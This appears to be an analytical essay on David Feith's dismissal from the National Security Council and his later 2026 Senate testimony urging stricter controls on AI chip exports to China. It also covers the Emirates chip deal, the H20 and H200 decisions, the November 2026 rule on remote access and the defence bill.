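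The one specific complaint about David Feith concerned his father. Loomer told the Times she objected to David Feith partly because of Douglas Feith's political views when he served under President George W. Bush. As under secretary of defense, Douglas Feith helped plan the Iraq war, which Trump has often called a disaster. David Feith was at school when his father took the job. Loomer also said her objection was unrelated to the chip negotiations.

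Other explanations had more to do with Waltz. A source told Jewish Insider that Waltz had angered Wiles and Gor by trying to hire people without the personnel office's vetting. In March he had mistakenly added the editor of The Atlantic to a group chat on the messaging app Signal, where top officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. After that, the source said, he had too little standing to protect his staff. This fits what sources told Reuters about problems with the dismissed officials' vetting and backgrounds.

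David Leonhardt of The New York Times suggested on the PBS programme that the people Loomer wanted out were more hawkish than those she wanted in. That is true of Feith, but a hard line on China was not enough to get someone dismissed. Ivan Kanapathy, the senior director for Asia, was as hawkish as Feith, and Loomer publicly attacked him the same week over his ties to a consulting firm. Kanapathy was still on the Institute for Global Affairs' list of NSC staff in July.

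These explanations are compatible. Loomer could have supplied names that Gor's office was ready to act on, and Waltz could have been unable to stop it. None of the explanations involves anything Feith did as senior director. Waltz lost his own job on 1 May, and Curlee writes that by June the NSC had fewer than 50 policy experts. The July list includes a successor to Walsh but no senior director for technology, though it does not cover all staff.

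### The Emirates deal after Feith left

After Feith left, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became a key figure in the Emirates negotiations, according to the Times. Sacks thought the United States would win the AI race by getting the world's data centres to run on American chips, and he argued that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited with proper safeguards. He said that if the Gulf states could not finance American AI, they would finance China's.

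In early May a new proposal raised the number of chips for the Emirates from about 100,000 a year to 500,000, with a fifth of them for G42. Several senior officials tried to block or toughen it. They wanted the Emirates to first promise to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that more demands could make the deal fail and that later talks would settle the security terms. Trump announced the agreement in Abu Dhabi in mid-May. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, the Commerce Department let G42 buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in November, about a third of its yearly share in the proposal.

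The Times focused mainly on a second deal, also made in May, in which MGX agreed to use a digital currency from World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment. The Trump family founded World Liberty with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, who was also pressing for the Emirates to get their chips. The Times found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

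The White House said the cryptocurrency deal was "totally unrelated to any government business". It said Witkoff had been briefed on the chip talks but had not taken part. It also said Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal and had joined the negotiations only in May. The Times reported that Sacks had argued for the sales in meetings from late April.

The Times wrote that Feith's dismissal "turned the tide" for the Emirates. Feith had opposed what the Emirates wanted, and six weeks after he lost his job, they got most of it. But this does not show that anyone fired him because of the chips, and the Times does not say so. Loomer denies it, and her campaign also targeted officials who worked on intelligence, Congress and the United Nations.

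It is more plausible that his removal helped the Emirates, whatever the motive, because they lost a well-placed opponent with his own plan. It is harder to say how much it helped. Sacks was already becoming involved in the talks. Sheikh Tahnoon said he had met Sacks in March to discuss AI investments, and on 31 March, two days before Loomer's meeting, the White House counsel gave Sacks an ethics waiver that let him take part in decisions affecting his holdings. Trump wanted something to announce on his trip to the Gulf, and officials more senior than Feith fought the deal in May and lost. Feith could not have vetoed the deal, though he might have delayed it or won tougher terms.

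### The H20 after Feith left

The H20 is a useful comparison because the administration became stricter on it after Feith's dismissal. On 4 April, the day after the firings, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put on hold planned H20 controls that had been ready to take effect that week. One of their sources said the change came after Nvidia promised new investments in American data centres.

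The pause did not last. On 9 April, the day of NPR's report, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement, which was in practice a ban, on 15 April and expected it to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments. Feith may have helped to prepare the restriction, but other people made the final decision.

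The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Feith had been out of office for four months by then, and he was at the Hudson Institute when Trump agreed in December to let China buy the more powerful H200.

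## The Hudson Institute and the case for stricter chip controls, 2025–2026

Feith joined the Hudson Institute between his dismissal in April 2025 and mid-October, when he appeared at an event there with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Hudson Welcomes David Feith, Michael Solon, and Nathan Simington to Research Staff*, the institute's president, John Walters, said that Feith's efforts had left the country "better positioned" in its economic and technological struggle with the Party. Feith's subjects at Hudson include AI and export controls, much as they did at the NSC. He has also kept his adjunct fellowship at CNAS, according to his Hudson biography.

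Feith also has a business in the same field. According to Capstone's profile, he is co-founder and managing partner of Project Argus, which advises start-ups, multinationals and investors. Such clients may gain or lose from the laws he recommends. For example, one bill he supports would press Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines to follow American rules, which would help their American competitors. The first page of his 2026 Senate testimony lists his Hudson title and two of his government posts but not the firm. There is no sign that a client shaped his views, since he defended chip controls in 2023 and pushed for stricter ones inside the government. Still, the profile names no clients, so readers can't tell whether any of them would benefit from a particular proposal.

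### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, which Trump had said in November should not go to China. In his June 2026 testimony, Feith treated the decision as a second retreat, after the reversal on the H20 in July 2025. He called the H200 "far beyond anything China can produce at scale", so holding back only the newest chips would still let Chinese developers buy better hardware than they could get at home.

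The decision had little immediate effect. The Commerce Department attached fairly strict licensing rules, and China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as Washington. Some Chinese officials may have wanted to make the country's labs buy from Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or getting better chips by other routes. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December 2026, but Nvidia had stopped making them. If Beijing was rejecting the chips, looser American rules alone would not win back Nvidia's Chinese customers.

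### The argument of the June 2026 testimony

Feith testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, on 11 June 2026. His written statement begins with what he called "personalized power": AI can help doctors fit a treatment to one patient, but it can also help an army find individual enemies, as in Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 12-day war in 2025. It can also help a government track its citizens through their voices, faces, movements, purchases and medical records. Feith asked whether this power would belong to governments that answer to voters and courts or to authoritarian ones, above all Beijing.

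This ideological argument was largely missing from his South China Sea articles, and it builds on his warnings at CNAS about Chinese data collection. It is a good reason to care who leads in AI, but a weaker reason to control chips. A police state can track people with fairly small models and the chips it already owns. The Israeli strikes and the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian bombers that he cited also did not obviously depend on the huge models that chip controls make harder to build.

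Feith named five factors that would help decide the AI contest between the United States and China: talent, capital, energy, data and compute. He granted that China was strong in many of them, but thought compute would probably be decisive because the most advanced AI increasingly benefits from scale. He called compute China's "principal chokepoint" because the United States and its allies have much more of it and China struggles to make good chips in quantity. He argued that unclear rules and weak enforcement were wasting this advantage.

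Feith was careful to present strict controls as Trump's own policy, citing the president's remarks on Blackwell and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and complained that the government had not carried it out. Most of his specific criticisms concerned the Commerce Department and its Bureau of Industry and Security.

### The compute figures

Feith took his figures from other researchers. For chip quality, he relied on a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, which put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and projected that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. Feith added that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, a comparison he took from a May 2026 article by Hannah Petrovic and Azeem Azhar in the newsletter Exponential View.

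The quantity figures come from an October 2025 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute measured computing power in units of the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and forecast that in 2026 the United States would produce 6.89 million units and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Huawei's output would be 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the American total, which Feith rounded to 1 to 2 per cent. The rounding makes little difference, but the forecast range is wide, with American output between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. "US production" presumably means chips designed in America, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them.

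These numbers cover one year's new chips. They overstate the American lead in the computing power developers can use, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It puts the American figure at about seven times the Chinese one in 2027 if Trump takes a looser, deal-making approach, and twelve times if he enforces strict controls. Both leads are large, but much smaller than the one in Feith's production figures.

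For the scale of smuggling, Feith cited Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In April 2026 she estimated that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had reached China illegally through 2025. Her median of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, but that share is very uncertain because her range is so wide.

A B300 is much more powerful than an H100, so her numbers can't be compared directly with those for Huawei. But even if one B300 counts as four H100s, the highest forecast for Huawei's 2026 output is 640,000 H100s, slightly less than her median for smuggling. So by the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought in at least as much computing power as Huawei could make in 2026. Feith didn't make this comparison, though it would have helped his case for enforcement.

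### Seven gaps and six bills

Feith listed seven ways American technology was still reaching China. He asked the Senate to pass six bills, which cover five of them, and wanted Congress to question BIS more closely about the other two.

| Gap | How it works | Feith's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the H200 | Commerce can license chips one generation older than Blackwell | AI Overwatch Act: puts limits on chip exports into law and makes Commerce notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences |
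| Entity List | BIS adds few names, and listed firms can buy through unlisted subsidiaries | Oversight of BIS |
| Chipmaking machines | Chinese factories buy from Japan, the Netherlands and the offshore operations of American firms | MATCH Act: presses allies to adopt American controls and, if they refuse, applies US rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology |
| Remote access | Chinese companies rent chips in other countries through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act: extends export-control law to rented computing power |
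| Smuggling | Middlemen divert servers to China through third countries | Chip Security Act: makes chipmakers add technical measures that detect diversion |
| Overseas subsidiaries | Chinese firms' branches in Malaysia or Singapore could buy Blackwells that their parents could not | A full account from BIS of what companies shipped, and to whom |
| Distillation | Chinese labs query an American model many times and train their own on the answers | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act: identifies offenders and shares information with the models' owners |

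The sixth bill, the Chip EQUIP Act, would keep American chip factories from relying on Chinese machines if they receive public money. Feith also asked Congress to write into law the ICTS power he had discussed in his 2022 testimony, and to have Commerce use it to protect AI data centres from Chinese transformers, power inverters and other equipment that someone could tamper with remotely.

Feith thought chipmaking machines might matter most. Imported chips give China compute today, but the machines would let it make its own advanced chips for years.

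His points about the Entity List are less well supported. He wrote that BIS was on course to add fewer names in 2026 than in any year for a decade, but cited no source. He also called SMEE, China's main maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, an obvious candidate for action. But according to the title of the article he cited, the United States had already restricted SMEE, and its new spin-off was "another story", so the gap seems to be the spin-off. His complaint about subsidiaries is clearer. In 2025 Commerce issued a rule extending restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by a listed company, then shelved it when Beijing threatened to retaliate.

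The gap for overseas subsidiaries seems to have opened by accident. BIS had restricted sales to Chinese firms anywhere in the world since 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration made those restrictions part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, for what Feith called "some good reasons", but did not formally replace it. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that sales to overseas subsidiaries did need a licence. Feith asked how many Blackwell chips had been shipped in the meantime. He also suspected that a similar gap let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

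On smuggling, Feith pointed to the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. According to Reuters, the company's buyers included two Chinese universities that had military links and were already on the Entity List.

### Objections and replies

Many critics say controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Imran Khalid made this case in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus. He cited an analysis in the journal American Affairs that found China's chip equipment makers far more mature than had seemed plausible a few years earlier. He also noted Huawei's plans to produce 7-nanometre chips commercially in Shenzhen as early as 2026.

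Feith replied that China had built its high-speed rail, solar panel, battery, electric car and drone industries without comparable American controls. Beijing wanted self-reliance in chips long before 2022, he wrote, so loosening the rules would only "subsidize" the effort. His examples show that China can build an industry when nobody cuts off its supplies, but not that cutting them off makes no difference, and a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. But TSMC was already making 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018. Feith's best evidence is that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which Washington and the Dutch government have jointly kept from it since 2019.

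In Rhodium's scenarios, the American lead in 2030 under strict enforcement is 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and fivefold if it grows fast. Under the looser approach, the lead is fivefold with slow growth and threefold with fast growth. Strict controls produce the larger lead at either growth rate, but this comparison assumes that US policy does not affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. If the critics are right that strict controls would bring about the fast growth and looser ones the slow growth, the lead is fivefold under both policies.

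Wessner (2026) took a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Wessner argued that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should pair targeted restrictions with steady investment in innovation. Feith agreed that controls are no substitute for innovation, but none of his recommendations deals with research funding.

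Critics can also point to the strong models that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek built despite the controls. Feith did not list this among the objections he answered, but much of his testimony amounts to a reply. If Chinese labs use smuggled chips, rent others abroad and train on the answers of American models, their success partly reflects gaps in the controls. He also cited a collection of public statements, compiled by Konstantin Pilz, in which leaders of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms describe the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. These leaders have a reason to exaggerate, since they want more chips, but companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses. However, Feith also cited an Exponential View article on Huawei's chip whose title reflects the critics' view that American controls "created" the country's "toughest competition".

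Feith also described smuggling as one of the signs "of a policy that is biting". Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers badly want American chips and can't get enough of them legally. But if a third of China's compute arrived illegally, the controls were also failing on a large scale. Feith used the smuggling as evidence both that the controls work and that the government barely enforces them. Both can be true, but without stronger enforcement, the controls' full effect remains untested.

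The last dispute is about money. Jensen Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the same committee that December, that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Feith also wanted American technology to dominate world markets, but he thought Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was the wrong measure, because Chinese firms could use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then compete with American companies in other countries. This is plausible, but he didn't estimate how much revenue American firms would lose or what they would have done with it.

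By late 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A company in an allied country would therefore bear much of the cost of the controls that Feith considered most important, which helps explain why Washington has had trouble getting allies to agree.

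### The November 2026 rule and the defence bill

BIS acted on remote access five months after Feith's testimony. In its 15 November announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the NSC wrote and directed the new rule, an odd statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Rhodium calls the episode a "Commerce coup" by Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the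 numbers it handles. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators must add together data centres they run as a single network. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The new requirement closes much of the gap that Feith described, but probably not all of it. He had complained that Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or "even Ashburn, Virginia". The requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company might also stay under the threshold by spreading its work across unconnected data centres.

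The rule also addressed some of his other complaints. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and further restricts how foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese clients. In June, Feith had cited a Bloomberg investigation of the company when he complained that Commerce had evidently listed no one over smuggling in the region. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had stalled the listing for months.

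Bessent said on television that no new law was necessary: "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick joins Trump's China trip as Congress moves to tighten chip curbs*). Feith had also asked for better enforcement, but his account of the previous 18 months is a fair argument for legislation. The Trump administration had undone Biden's restriction on remote access and shelved its own rule on subsidiaries under pressure from Beijing. A later administration could drop the November rule just as easily, but only Congress can repeal a law.

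Three of Feith's six bills were close to passing by early December. In July Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, and that the last approval they needed was Scott's.

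That morning Scott opened a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" with the words "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told him that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Feith had asked in June for closer oversight of this kind.

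Negotiators had softened parts of the package. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar firms from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now need American permission. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their controls into line. The three bills do not include the Remote Access Security Act, but the Overwatch Act now addresses Chinese firms' use of overseas data centres. The act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would not ban the H200, though Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.
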